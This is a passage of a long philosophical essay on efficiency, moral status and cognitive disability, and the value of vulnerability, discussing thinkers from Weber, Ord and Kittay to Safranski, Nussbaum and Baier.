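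Historians have disputed how much Calvinism contributed to the rise of capitalism, but even if Weber was wrong about that, a habit can outlive its purpose. He thought the rise of capitalism was part of a wider process, rationalisation, in which calculation, explicit rules and expert methods spread through business, law and government. He distinguished two ways in which an economy can be rational. It is formally rational to the extent that people can calculate what they are doing in numbers, usually sums of money, and substantively rational to the extent that the results serve some value, such as everyone having enough to eat. A firm that keeps perfect accounts can be rational in the first sense while making something that does nobody any good.

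Calculation also favours whatever is easy to count. The management scholar Mintzberg argues that pursuing efficiency pushes people towards economic benefits because these are usually easier to measure than social ones. He says we are efficient when we eat fast food instead of good food. In the care home, counting empty plates is much easier than measuring whether a conversation cheered someone up.

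The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases in which a person with rich and rather vague values adopts a simple measure of them, then lets the measure replace them. For example, a woman buys a step-counting watch because she wants to be healthy. A year later she is walking round the kitchen at midnight, when she ought to be asleep, to reach ten thousand steps.

Max Horkheimer, another German philosopher, blamed a change in what people understood by reason. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he contrasted objective reason, through which philosophers such as Plato had expected to discover what ends are worth pursuing, with subjective reason, which people use only to find means to ends they already have. He thought modern people recognised only subjective reason, which other writers call instrumental reason. By this standard, he observed, a walk out of the city to a riverbank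 is reasonable only if it serves some other purpose, such as restoring the walker's strength for work.

This is a little unfair. If a man wants to see the river, even someone who thinks that reason only serves our desires can agree that walking there is sensible. But she cannot say that he would be missing something if he had no wish to see it. Horkheimer was right that this is a loss, but that does not prove that objective reason exists.

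In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Ellul (1954) defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. *Ellul and Technique* explains that machines were not his main concern, since they are only a by-product of technique. The word also covers methods of organising an office or training an athlete. Ellul thought people hardly choose such methods any longer, because once somebody finds the most efficient one, everyone else feels bound to adopt it. The ancient Greeks, he believed, had science but deliberately limited its practical use because they saw it as part of wisdom.

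"Absolute efficiency" is an odd phrase, since a method can only be efficient at producing a particular output. Which carer's method is the most efficient depends on whether someone has chosen meals or company as the output. If Ellul was right that people feel they have no choice of method, this may be partly because they have forgotten that somebody chose the output.

Hannah Arendt argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that if usefulness is the final standard, there is nothing left for things to be useful *for*. She quotes the eighteenth-century writer Lessing, who asked the utilitarians of his day, "what is the use of use?" A carpenter cuts down a tree to get wood and uses the wood to make a table. While he is working, the table is the end that justifies the cutting and sawing. But someone who judges everything by its use will ask what the finished table is for, and if the answer is supper,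 what supper is for, so every end becomes a means as soon as it is reached.

We could end the series of ends by saying that everything is for the people who use it. Arendt thought Kant had tried to do this by making human beings ends in themselves. She worried that everything else would then become mere material, so that a tree, for example, would be only a source of timber. Like Aristotle's argument against an endless series of ends, hers does not establish which things are worth having for themselves. But it does rule out efficiency as the final standard, because efficiency is usefulness measured against the resources it takes.

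### Leisure, games and an old gardener

Josef Pieper published *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* in 1948, when Germany was rebuilding after the war. He thought people were beginning to see all of life, even their time off, in terms of work. A break, whether an hour or three weeks long, is for the sake of the work that follows. Leisure may also refresh us, but that is not why we want it. Pieper described it as a receptive state and compared it to falling asleep, which we can do only by letting go.

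Two friends who sit by a river until dark have produced nothing, and it would be strange to suggest that they could have finished in half the time. They don't want the afternoon to end, so they have no reason to hurry through it as they would the washing-up. Pieper thought that leisure ultimately depended on religious worship, but a reader can reject this and still accept his distinction between leisure and a break.

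People who play games choose inefficient means on purpose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole. Carrying it down the fairway and dropping it in would be more efficient, but the rules forbid this and require her to use a club. She accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

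A golfer cares about efficiency within the game, since she wants to take as few strokes as she can. But letting players carry the ball would not improve golf. Suits even imagined a Utopia in which people had nothing left to do but play games.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen distinguishes two motives for taking up an unnecessary obstacle. Some people play because they want to win, either for its own sake or for a prize. Others adopt the goal of winning for a while because they want the struggle. They reverse the usual order by choosing an end for the sake of the means. A couple who play the same board game every Friday may both try hard to win, yet neither will read a strategy guide, because the games would stop being close.

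A defender of efficiency could reply that the real output is enjoyment, and that golf is an efficient way of getting it. This may be true of some golfers, but a player who got the same pleasure from a pill in five minutes might well think she had missed her game. Even if she would take the pill, under this reply enjoyment is the final standard, not efficiency.

The *Zhuangzi*, a collection of Daoist writings from ancient China, has a story about a man who refuses an efficient tool. It appears in the chapter *Heaven and Earth*, which the Chinese Text Project provides in James Legge's translation. Zi-gong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old man carrying water from a well in a jar to irrigate his vegetable garden. Zi-gong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever that could water a hundred plots in a day with very little effort. The gardener laughs angrily and says he knows about the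 device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that ingenious devices lead to a scheming mind, which loses its simplicity and becomes unsettled. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* translates the term for this state of mind as "machine heart".

Zi-gong is badly shaken. He had learned from Confucius that the way of the sage is to get great results with little strength, and he now decides that this is wrong.

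The gardener rejects the efficient method because he thinks it would make him a worse person, not because he wants an enjoyable struggle, as the golfer does. It is hard to believe that a lever would do this, since he already has a well, a jar and channels that he dug himself, and these don't seem to have corrupted him. But he may be right that a habit of mind can spread. A man who spends all day trying to get more for less effort may start to judge his friendships by what he gets out of them.

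When Confucius hears the story, he says that the gardener knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and that he looks after what is inside him but not what is outside. This criticism seems fair. It is fine for the old man to water his garden slowly if nobody else relies on it. But if a hungry village needed his vegetables, it would be reasonable to ask him to use the well-sweep, even if that disturbed his peace of mind.

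### The victims of waste

*The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) illustrates how much people can lose through waste. In its example, a $40,000 budget for fighting blindness could provide one blind person in the United States with a guide dog, including training for both. The same money could pay for eye surgery, at less than $20 a patient, for more than 2,000 people in Africa with trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. If all these people matter equally, buying the dog wastes about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

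Health budgets rarely offer a choice like this, so Ord turns to more realistic ones. He compares illnesses using the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by its severity. Suppose a disease makes a man deaf for the last ten years of his life and kills him five years early. If deafness has a weight of 33.3%, the disease accounts for 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs.

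Ord uses estimates from a 2006 compendium to compare five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs do about 50 times as much good per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, an illness that affects AIDS patients, and educating high-risk groups does about 1,400 times as much. Across 108 health measures of all kinds, $1,000 prevents the loss of between 0.02 and 300 disability-adjusted life years, with a median of 5. The most effective measure therefore does about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the least effective and 60 times as much as the median. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 prices and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each.

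Some people dislike comparing lives with money. Ord replies that when the budget is fixed, the comparison is between saving a thousand lives and saving ten thousand. Others object that consequences are not all that matters. He answers that they are still very important, and that funding the better programme does not usually violate anyone's rights. He agrees that fairness matters, but thinks it rarely justifies losing 99% of the benefit.

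Persad, in *Cost-Effectiveness in Animal Health*, notes that other ethicists have criticised this approach. A common objection is that it disadvantages disabled people. With Ord's weight for deafness, ten more years of life for a deaf man count as only 6.67 healthy years, so a hospital trying to maximise healthy years would save a hearing man first, even though the deaf man may value his life just as much. Ord accepts that people can dispute the weights but points out that no reasonable change to them would close a hundredfold gap. This is a good answer when a ministry is choosing between programmes, but it does not resolve the objection when a hospital has one bed and must choose between the two men.

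The comparison between guide dogs and trachoma surgery needs some correction. The surgery turns the eyelashes away from the eye so that they stop scratching it, which mostly prevents blindness rather than curing it. The philosopher Peter Singer, who used the comparison in a talk, later admitted in a comment on *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* that he should have said "preventing". The price used in the comparison may also be too low. A later rough estimate put the cost of reversing a case of severe visual impairment at about $1,000, so the price of a guide dog would help 40 people instead of 2,000. According to *Revisiting guide dogs and blindness prevention*, effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have mostly stopped using the comparison.

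In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell found larger errors in the compendium's estimate for treating intestinal worms, which the compendium had presented as one of the best buys in global health. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of preventing the loss of one DALY from $3.41 to about $326. In Ord's units, the benefit fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000 to about 3, which is below his median. Ord had allowed for error by supposing that the best measures were ten times worse than they looked and the worst were ten times better, which would still leave the best 150 times as effective as the worst. The worm estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly 100. A donor should be wary of any single figure, but the mistake is also a reason to measure more carefully, since money spent on the wrong programme could have helped someone else.

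### Efficiency as a duty

Even with these corrections, Ord's main point holds. If some programmes save ten times as many lives as others, an official who doesn't bother to find out which is letting people die. Efficiency matters in ordinary markets too. Econlib, an online economics library, concedes that economic efficiency "is not the highest good in life", but argues that without the prices that promote efficiency, milk could not reach hungry infants who live far from any cows.

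The official owes it to her patients to be efficient. Ord's calculations count years of healthy life, which people want for many things, including afternoons by the river. Wasting the money would be wrong only if it could have helped someone.

Doing her duty may not make the official's own life go well. She might run the most cost-effective health programme in the world and still be lonely. A rich man who spends his inheritance on racehorses might enjoy himself very much, although he could have saved hundreds of lives with the money. We can blame him for this without claiming that he would have been happier if he had given it away.

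How much morality can require of people is a difficult question, and an argument about how to spend a health budget does not show whether this duty extends to every hour of the day. The two friends by the river could have worked overtime and sent their pay to a clinic. If a woman did give up all her free afternoons to do this, we would admire her for making a sacrifice, and it would be a sacrifice only because the afternoons were good.

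The second carer may have to make a smaller sacrifice of the same kind. If nine residents need lunch and she is the only person on duty, she should not spend twenty minutes talking to each of the first three while the others go hungry. She would be right to hurry, even though the residents could reasonably wish she didn't have to.

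## Intelligence and the worth of persons

A woman in a care home who no longer recognises her son has as strong a claim to be fed as a retired judge who lives there. Most people would add that her life matters as much as his, and that killing her would be just as wrong. But when asked why it is worse to kill a human being than a squirrel, many of the same people will answer that human beings can think, talk and make plans. These views are hard to reconcile. If people matter because of what their minds can do, the judge should matter more than the woman, and a great physicist should matter more than either.

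In Christianity Today's *Don't Conflate Intelligence with Value* (2025), the software engineer Chris Krycho calls it perverse to measure people's worth by their intelligence. He points out that we would then owe less to people with advanced dementia or severe mental disabilities than to a brilliant composer. A being far cleverer than any human would also outrank all of us, much as we think we outrank squirrels. We could avoid this result if some mental ability gave people their status but having more of that ability didn't raise it.

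### Rawls's threshold

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed an ability of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that we owe equal justice to all moral persons, meaning anyone capable of having a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. People have these capacities to different degrees, but they only need to meet a minimum. Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however near they are to the centre. The minimum is also low enough that a man who cannot do long division may meet it, since he may want to be a gardener and see that it is unfair to leave all the washing-up to his sister.

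Critics ask why differences in degree don't count among people who have the relevant capacity. If a little of it gives a person much greater worth than a squirrel, we might expect more of it to increase her worth further. Rawls has a reasonable answer. He thought of justice as the fair terms on which people cooperate, so what matters is whether someone can understand those terms and keep to them. Similarly, everyone who passes a driving test gets the same right to use the road, however well they drive.

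The answer is less convincing if moral status depends on how valuable a mind is. Someone could then draw a smaller circle inside Rawls's for beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above a squirrel's, and give those beings a higher status than ours.

People who lack the capacity for moral personality are a greater difficulty. Rawls included babies because they have this capacity, though they have not developed it yet. He admitted that people who permanently lack it might present a problem, but he set that problem aside. He claimed only that moral personality is enough for a person to be owed equal justice, not that it is necessary, but he offered no other basis for equal justice.

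### Price and dignity

Kant had a stronger reason for refusing to rank people. In the *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he says that everything has either a price, which means something equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, which means nothing can. Skill and diligence at work have a market price, and wit and a lively imagination have what he calls a fancy price, because people enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

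Intelligence, in the sense of an ability to reach goals, is like a cook's skill, and a person's dignity doesn't depend on how much of it they have. Suppose a restaurant loses a cook who can prepare forty meals an hour. The owner can replace her skill by hiring another fast cook, or two who each prepare twenty, but it would be monstrous to tell her children that he had replaced *her*. If a rival is twice as fast, his work may be worth twice her wages, but he doesn't have twice her dignity, because dignity doesn't come in amounts that we can add up.

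For Kant, a person's dignity doesn't depend on a dignified manner. According to The New Atlantis (2008), the philosopher Aurel Kolnai was more interested in dignity as a quality that inspires reverence, which even a cat or a landscape can have. A man singing drunkenly on a bus lacks this quality but still has dignity in Kant's sense.

Kant's distinction keeps clever people from ranking above everyone else, but it still makes dignity depend on a capacity for morality, which he thought required reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* suggests that if Kant believed all human beings have full moral status, he may have been too generous in assuming that they all have the capacity for autonomy, or governing oneself by reason. His view would then have the same difficulty as Rawls's with people who will never have that capacity.

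### McMahan's students and the squirrels

Some philosophers accept that certain human beings have a lower status than the rest. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan describes asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel outside the window. They mention self-consciousness, language, planning and knowing right from wrong. He cannot recall any student mentioning membership in the human species or an immortal soul. McMahan agrees with the students that our higher status comes from our higher psychological capacities.

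McMahan considers people who have had mental capacities no higher than a chimpanzee's from birth. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter is severely disabled, has questioned whether we can be certain such people exist, or even what the comparison means. McMahan replies that the human brain develops gradually. A foetus of seven months is not self-conscious, understands no words and cannot reason about means and ends, while a chimpanzee has each of these capacities to some extent. If a genetic defect or an injury stopped the brain's development at that point, the child might grow up with a mind below a chimpanzee's level. McMahan argues that if such people share our moral status, it cannot be for the reason his students gave.

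It is less clear how many people fit this description. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* criticizes philosophers for tending to ignore the diagnostic criteria and describe these disabilities in provocative terms. A person can have little or no apparent understanding of language, and need constant help, without having less of a mind than a chimpanzee.

Peter Singer thinks that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978) explains that, in his view, racism would be wrong even if one group really were less intelligent, because that would be no reason to give its members' needs less weight. An equally painful toothache therefore counts as much in a farmhand or a dog as in a physicist. But in *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer recommends replacing the belief that all human lives are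 equally valuable with a graduated view that also applies to animals. He has argued elsewhere that a being who can make plans for the future loses more by dying.

This protects the farmhand's interest in healthy teeth better than his interest in staying alive, since the physicist may have more elaborate plans. Singer could reply that the differences between ordinary adults are too small and too hard to measure for anyone to act on. But that reply would not protect either man from a being as far above them in intelligence as they are above a dog.

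Many people will refuse to believe that a severely disabled child's life is worth less than theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some critics find it unnecessary and offensive to compare cognitively disabled people with animals. The philosophers who make this comparison draw attention to how badly people treat chimpanzees. Their argument could be a reason to treat chimpanzees better but also, unfortunately, a reason to treat some people worse.

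*A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* defends the common view that people with profound intellectual disabilities have the same moral status as everyone else, and a higher status than any animal. Its authors admit that they don't have a fully satisfying theory to explain this view, and that the most satisfying account of moral status they know implies the view is false. The title refers to G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had two hands than he was of any philosophical premise that implied he didn't. Similarly, we may be more certain that people with profound intellectual disabilities have full moral status than we are of any theory of moral status.

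Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay denies that any argument should persuade us to allow painful and dangerous experiments on a disabled child who could not benefit from them. McMahan thinks that even our firmest convictions need scrutiny, and Singer gives them no special authority. Singer is right that people have been certain of terrible things. Many slave-owners were sure that slavery was right, but they also profited from it. The conviction that nobody may experiment on a disabled child protects someone who can't defend herself, and those who hold it don't profit from it, so there is at least one less reason to distrust it.

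McMahan suspects the conviction is not very deep. He knows of nobody who argues for spending more on people with radical cognitive limitations when the same money would do more good for others. But reluctance to pay is poor evidence of what people believe. Most parents would agree that a stranger's child matters as much as their own, and they still spend nearly everything on their own.

### What other human beings can do

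Perhaps a person's status depends on the kind of creature she is, not on what she can do herself. Christianity Today describes a long Christian tradition that connects the image of God with reason but distinguishes the natural capacity of a kind from the ability of an individual. Human beings are the kind of creature that reasons. A newborn and a man with late-stage dementia belong to this kind, although neither can reason now.

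McMahan criticizes a similar idea about welfare, that we should judge how badly off someone is by what is normal for her species. He argues that high mental capacities are only statistically normal for human beings, so they can't be part of the nature of someone born without them. The norm also changes over time. If we take the average over the whole history of the species, our remote ancestors become worse off as their descendants grow cleverer, although their own lives haven't changed. If we instead compare people with others of the same age, the ordinary decline of old age isn't a misfortune, because it is normal at eighty.

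His arguments also create a difficulty for the view about status, since it isn't clear why a woman's status should depend on what other members of her species can do. A man doesn't qualify as a pilot because his brothers can fly. A defender might answer that a human being who can't reason is missing part of her nature, as a blind puppy is, whereas a stone that can't see is missing nothing. McMahan replies that this already assumes a view about what human beings are supposed to be like. If a bad trait such as envy were nearly universal, nobody would say that a man without it had failed to realise his nature.

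Krycho does not need to win this argument, because he thinks everyone bears the image of God, whatever their abilities. But people who don't share his faith will need another reason to believe that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability.

### Kittay and her daughter

In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay looks for the basis of dignity in relationships between people. Her adult daughter, Sesha, cannot speak, walk unaided or look after herself, and nobody is sure how much she understands. She is affectionate and loves music and playing in water.

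Soon after Sesha moved into a group home, the director saw someone wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom in a towel. The room was near the lounge, and young men might have been in the corridor. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had a storeroom turned into a more private bedroom. Kittay was impressed but puzzled, because if dignity depends on making choices, or on feeling shame when others ignore them, Sesha might have had no dignity to offend.

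The director may have been cautious because Sesha might have minded and been unable to say so. But Kittay thinks that Sesha has full dignity even if she couldn't mind, and criticises theories that imply otherwise. Steven Lukes bases equal respect on the capacity to form intentions and purposes, which he says everyone has "except the mentally defective or deranged". Kittay complains that he makes this exception without hesitation. Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities is broader and includes play and affection, but it also includes practical reasoning and political life, so she has to call a life like Sesha's tragic. Kittay believes that basing dignity on any norm of human functioning will exclude somebody. She wonders whether philosophers put reason first because reasoning is what they do.

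Kittay herself proposes that dignity comes from care. Human beings look after the sick, the disabled and the old far more than any other animals do, and she thinks this is as much a moral capacity as reasoning is. Everyone who reaches adulthood has also received care. When people say, as they sometimes do, that an enemy soldier or a homeless man is also "some mother's child", she takes them to mean that he deserves what any mother's child deserves. The "mother" can be anyone, including a man or an unrelated woman, who took responsibility for him and treated his well-being as bound up with their own.

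The obvious problem is a baby whom everyone abandons. Kittay replies that a baby who survives must have had some care. If a newborn dies in a community where nobody would have taken it in, she accepts that it did not yet have equal dignity, though it may have had a weaker kind from belonging to the human group. This is hard to believe, because a baby left on a hillside seems to have a stronger complaint against the rest of us than a baby with a devoted mother. Mothers also tend to think they care for their children because the children matter, and not the other way round. Kittay says that in caring for someone we both recognise her dignity and confer it, but we can only recognise dignity that is already there.

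Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, argues that Kittay's and McMahan's theories don't adequately support their conclusions about disabled and abandoned infants. He thinks the real justification in both cases is deeply held conviction. This seems fair to Kittay, who is surer of Sesha's dignity than most people are of any theory. It also suggests that she doesn't need to claim that care *creates* dignity, since she may have come to see Sesha's dignity by caring for her.

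### How good the lives of disabled people are

McMahan and Kittay also disagree about welfare. McMahan thinks that knowledge, difficult achievements and intimate relationships based on deep mutual understanding all require high mental capacities, so someone without these capacities could not have as good a life as most people, even in ideal surroundings. He says that most of us would not exchange some fixed number of ordinary years for any number of contented years without these capacities, a choice much like the one between Haydn and the oyster. Kittay replies that Sesha has a very good life, with love, laughter, good food and great music. McMahan allows that if no animal can appreciate music, a person who can may not be radically limited in his sense of the term.

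Many disabled people, unlike Sesha, can speak for themselves. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. They called this a paradox because most outsiders think such people's daily lives are undesirable. But almost half gave a lower rating, so the study doesn't show that disability makes no difference to quality of life.

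The Independent Living Institute lists several earlier studies with similar results. Three quarters of people with spinal cord injuries rated their quality of life as good or excellent, and fewer than a third of quadriplegics who used ventilators were dissatisfied with their lives. Patients in rehabilitation after spinal injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed than that. But in a later study, a large American health survey of 2004, adults with limited activity reported more recent days of poor physical or mental health than other adults.

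One explanation for the high ratings is that people adjust. *Disabled But Not Despairing* (The Dish, 2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who says that someone who would once have been content only with a ten-mile walk may decide that half a mile is fine. A sceptic may say that this person has lowered his standards, as a prisoner may learn to be grateful for a window. Kittay herself warns that people can get so used to bad treatment that they stop noticing it.

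The other explanation is that outsiders are wrong. The title of Koch's (2000) reply to Albrecht and Devlieger, *The illusion of paradox*, suggests as much, since the ratings are paradoxical only if we trust the outsiders. The study of hospital staff supports this explanation, because the staff were judging how depressed their patients felt, not what standards the patients ought to have. But both explanations can be true. If a man loses the use of his legs, takes up chess and comes to love it, he has adjusted, and anyone who predicted he would be miserable was wrong.

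This shows that outsiders can badly misjudge a life. It is not direct evidence about people who cannot answer questions, but it is a reason to be careful about McMahan's estimate too.

Even if he is right about welfare, lower welfare does not imply lower moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some health economists give less weight to years lived with a disability, and defenders of this practice insist that it is consistent with disabled people having full moral status.

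### Intelligence as a reason to rule

People have often used supposed differences in intelligence to decide who should rule. Cave (2017), in *Intelligence*, remembers growing up in England when tens of thousands of eleven-year-olds took an IQ test called the 11-Plus. Those who did best went to grammar schools, which prepared them for university and the professions, while others went to schools that prepared them for skilled or less skilled work. Cave argues that calling someone intelligent is always also a judgment about what that person is allowed to do.

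In a talk that the Centre for Science and Policy summarises, Cave traces this attitude to the high value Plato and Aristotle placed on thinking. Mad in America's *Intelligence* quotes his view that Kant belongs to the same history, because Kant called beings without reason "things" and gave them only relative value as means. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) connects the idea of intelligence with patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. Men who claimed to reason better than women, or Europeans who claimed to reason better than the people they conquered, could present their power as deserved.

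Francis Galton gave the ranking of people a scientific form. As Martschenko explains, his *Hereditary Genius* (1869) argued that superior mental ability ran in the families of Europe's most eminent men. Galton founded eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded even though she had done well at school.

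This history does not refute the claim that intelligence gives people their worth, because people can misuse a true theory, as they used good chemistry to make poison gas. A defender of the claim could say that Virginia's officials misapplied it, since they were wrong about Buck. But this defence implies that sterilising her would have been less objectionable if she really had been slow to learn. Singer's point about racism also applies here, because correcting the officials' mistake about her intelligence would not have corrected their moral mistake. The objection to the theory is that it could lead to terrible conclusions even when people got the facts right.

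The history also gives us a reason to be suspicious of whoever draws up the ranking, since the people who decided what counted as intelligence generally ranked high by their own standard.

The writer Becker hears the same attitude in a more recent remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Discussing the energy it takes to train an AI model, Altman said that training a human takes energy too, including about twenty years of food "before you become smart". Becker objects that this implies the food is wasted on anyone who never becomes smart. Altman was comparing energy use, so Becker may be reading too much into the remark, but the comparison does treat childhood as an input and intelligence as the output.

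### Whether spirit is a better criterion

The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski thinks that intelligent machines should lead us to give up the idea that intelligence makes human beings special. The title of his essay *Die vierte Kränkung* (2026) means roughly "the fourth blow". Freud had said that science dealt human vanity three blows. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we share ancestors with apes, and Freud that the conscious mind is not in charge. For Safranski, the fourth blow is that machines now outdo us at intellectual work. According to a column in Mint, he concludes that spirit, in German *Geist*, has always made us special, and that we were wrong to think intelligence did.

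In Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, Safranski says that living intelligence sits in a body and is always surrounded by moods and memories. He calls the more mechanical part of our thinking dead spirit. He expects that people will soon have no chance against machines at mathematics or chess, though at chess this has been true for years, and he is happy to leave such things to them. Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* reports that he thinks machines lack, among other things, fear, empathy, morality, a will, a body and any relation to themselves.

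Safranski has a good point about intelligence on its own. If a program can beat every human being at chess and we still see nothing wrong with deleting it, we don't believe that skill at chess is enough for moral status. But intelligence might add to the worth of a being that has feelings. An ability also doesn't become less valuable because a machine has it, just as the gramophone didn't make singing less valuable. Safranski asks what sets human beings apart, but that need not be the reason they matter.

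Mint objects that he simply assumes machines can never become conscious. If one did, he would have to consider whether it also had spirit. This challenges his claim that only human beings have spirit, but not the claim that spirit is what matters.

Whether spirit is a better criterion than intelligence depends on what spirit includes. Ute Körner Literary Agent's *The Fourth Offence* describes the book as a reminder that human beings are conscious, feel emotions, can reflect on their behaviour and decide freely. If spirit requires all of these, a newborn baby doesn't have it and Sesha may not either, so Safranski faces the same difficulty as Rawls and Kant. If it requires only consciousness and feelings, the baby and Sesha both have it, whatever their intelligence. But then a dog has it too, and Safranski can no longer say that spirit makes human beings special.

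## Dependence, vulnerability and love

Fear is one of the things Safranski says machines lack, and most people would be glad to have less of it themselves. But a being with nothing to fear might also miss a good deal that makes life worth living. Several philosophers have argued that some goods exist only for beings who can be hurt. Put simply, the argument is:

1. Love, trust and courage are parts of a flourishing life, meaning a life that goes well as a whole.
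2. Nobody can love without being open to loss, trust without being open to betrayal, or be brave without facing danger.
3. So a flourishing life cannot be invulnerable.

The first premise has to mean that a life can't flourish without these things. Gardening is part of many good lives, but people can live well without it. But the argument works with only one of its three examples. If nobody can live well without love, and love leaves people open to loss, then no good life is invulnerable, whatever we think about courage.

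Courage is the weakest example, because it is useful only against danger, and even a brave firefighter would probably prefer a night without fires. If all danger disappeared, people would lose the chance to be brave, but it isn't obvious that their lives would be worse.

The Stoics would have rejected the first premise. They thought a good person could be happy whatever happened to him, as long as he did not let his happiness depend on things he could lose. Epictetus advised people to remind themselves, when they kissed a child, that the child was mortal, so that they would not be upset if the child died. It is hard to imagine a father doing this every night and still being a good father.

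### Friends and gods

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if he had all the other goods. He also thinks we don't wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, because a god is too far above a human being for the two to be friends. Besides, if we wish a friend well for his own sake, we must wish him things he can have while remaining what he is. Similarly, Aristotle says nobody would choose to have everything if he had to become someone else to get it.

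This seems to conflict with Aristotle's advice, two books later, to make ourselves immortal as far as we can. It also supports the argument less than it appears to, because his worry is about the distance between gods and human beings. If two friends became gods together, that distance would not separate them.

His remark about choosing to live without friends is more useful. Friends can die, move away or turn against us, so a person whose happiness needs friends can lose it through no fault of his own. Aristotle accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for him, someone without friends, children or power has fewer opportunities to act well and will accomplish little. On this explanation, we need friends rather as a carpenter needs tools. But this doesn't fit how people grieve, since a woman whose best friend has died misses her friend rather than an opportunity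 to be generous.

In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), a study of luck in Greek tragedy and philosophy, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats love and friendship as parts of living well, not just as means to it. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* observes that her idea of fragility depends on ranking these "relational goods" above external goods such as money. This ranking seems right, and the first premise depends on it too. A merchant who loses his ships can buy others and be as well off as before, but if his wife is part of his happiness and he loses her, nothing he buys can restore it.

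Nussbaum thinks luck can damage a person's goodness as well as her happiness. As The New York Review of Books explains, the parts of a happy life can make conflicting demands on a person through no fault of her own. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king can sail to Troy only if he kills his daughter, but if he refuses, he abandons his allies. First Things quotes Nussbaum's claim that good people run more risks than bad ones, since courage, political commitment and love of friends lead them into danger.

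Nussbaum put the point more generally in a television interview quoted in Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility* (2014). To be good, she said, a person has to trust uncertain things outside her control, and in extreme circumstances this can shatter her. A good life is therefore "more like a plant than like a jewel", and its beauty can't be separated from its fragility. In Euripides's *Hecuba*, a queen trusts a friend to keep her youngest son safe during a war, and the friend murders him for his gold. She then loses her decency too, taking revenge by killing the friend's two sons and putting out his eyes.

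A rose that can survive a frost is no less beautiful, so the image of the plant, though attractive, doesn't show that people would lose something by becoming hardier. Nussbaum has to show that they would, and her most famous example is meant to do so.

### Odysseus and Calypso

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso falls in love with Odysseus and keeps him on her remote island. In Burton's retelling, *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality*, she offers him eternal life and youth, but he sits alone every day, pining for Ithaca. Odysseus admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso and will grow old. He still wants to go home, even if a god wrecks his ship again on the way.

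Nussbaum takes Odysseus to be choosing the love of Penelope, a mortal, ageing woman, over Calypso's unchanging splendour. Most readers want him to go because Penelope needs him. She has been holding off a houseful of suitors for years, and he can either help her or fail her. He can do very little for Calypso, who will never be ill or frightened.

However, Calypso's offer of immortality would also require Odysseus to live with a goddess he has tired of and never see his wife or son again. To test whether he values vulnerability, she would have to offer to send him home and make Penelope and Telemachus immortal too. He might well accept. Whether death itself makes life better is a separate question. As Homer tells it, the story shows that a man may give up his own safety for people he loves, but not that he wants them to be unsafe.

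### What trust involves

Trust is closely linked to vulnerability. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the New Zealand philosopher Baier offered a first definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She did not mean that people decide to accept this vulnerability. Baier (1997) later explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that trust need not begin with a voluntary act, such as accepting an offer of marriage, and that a trusting person need not think about the possibility of betrayal. Babies trust their parents long before they can think about being let down.

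Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his routine. We can rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profits to keep poison out of the food and also trust him not to want his customers poisoned.

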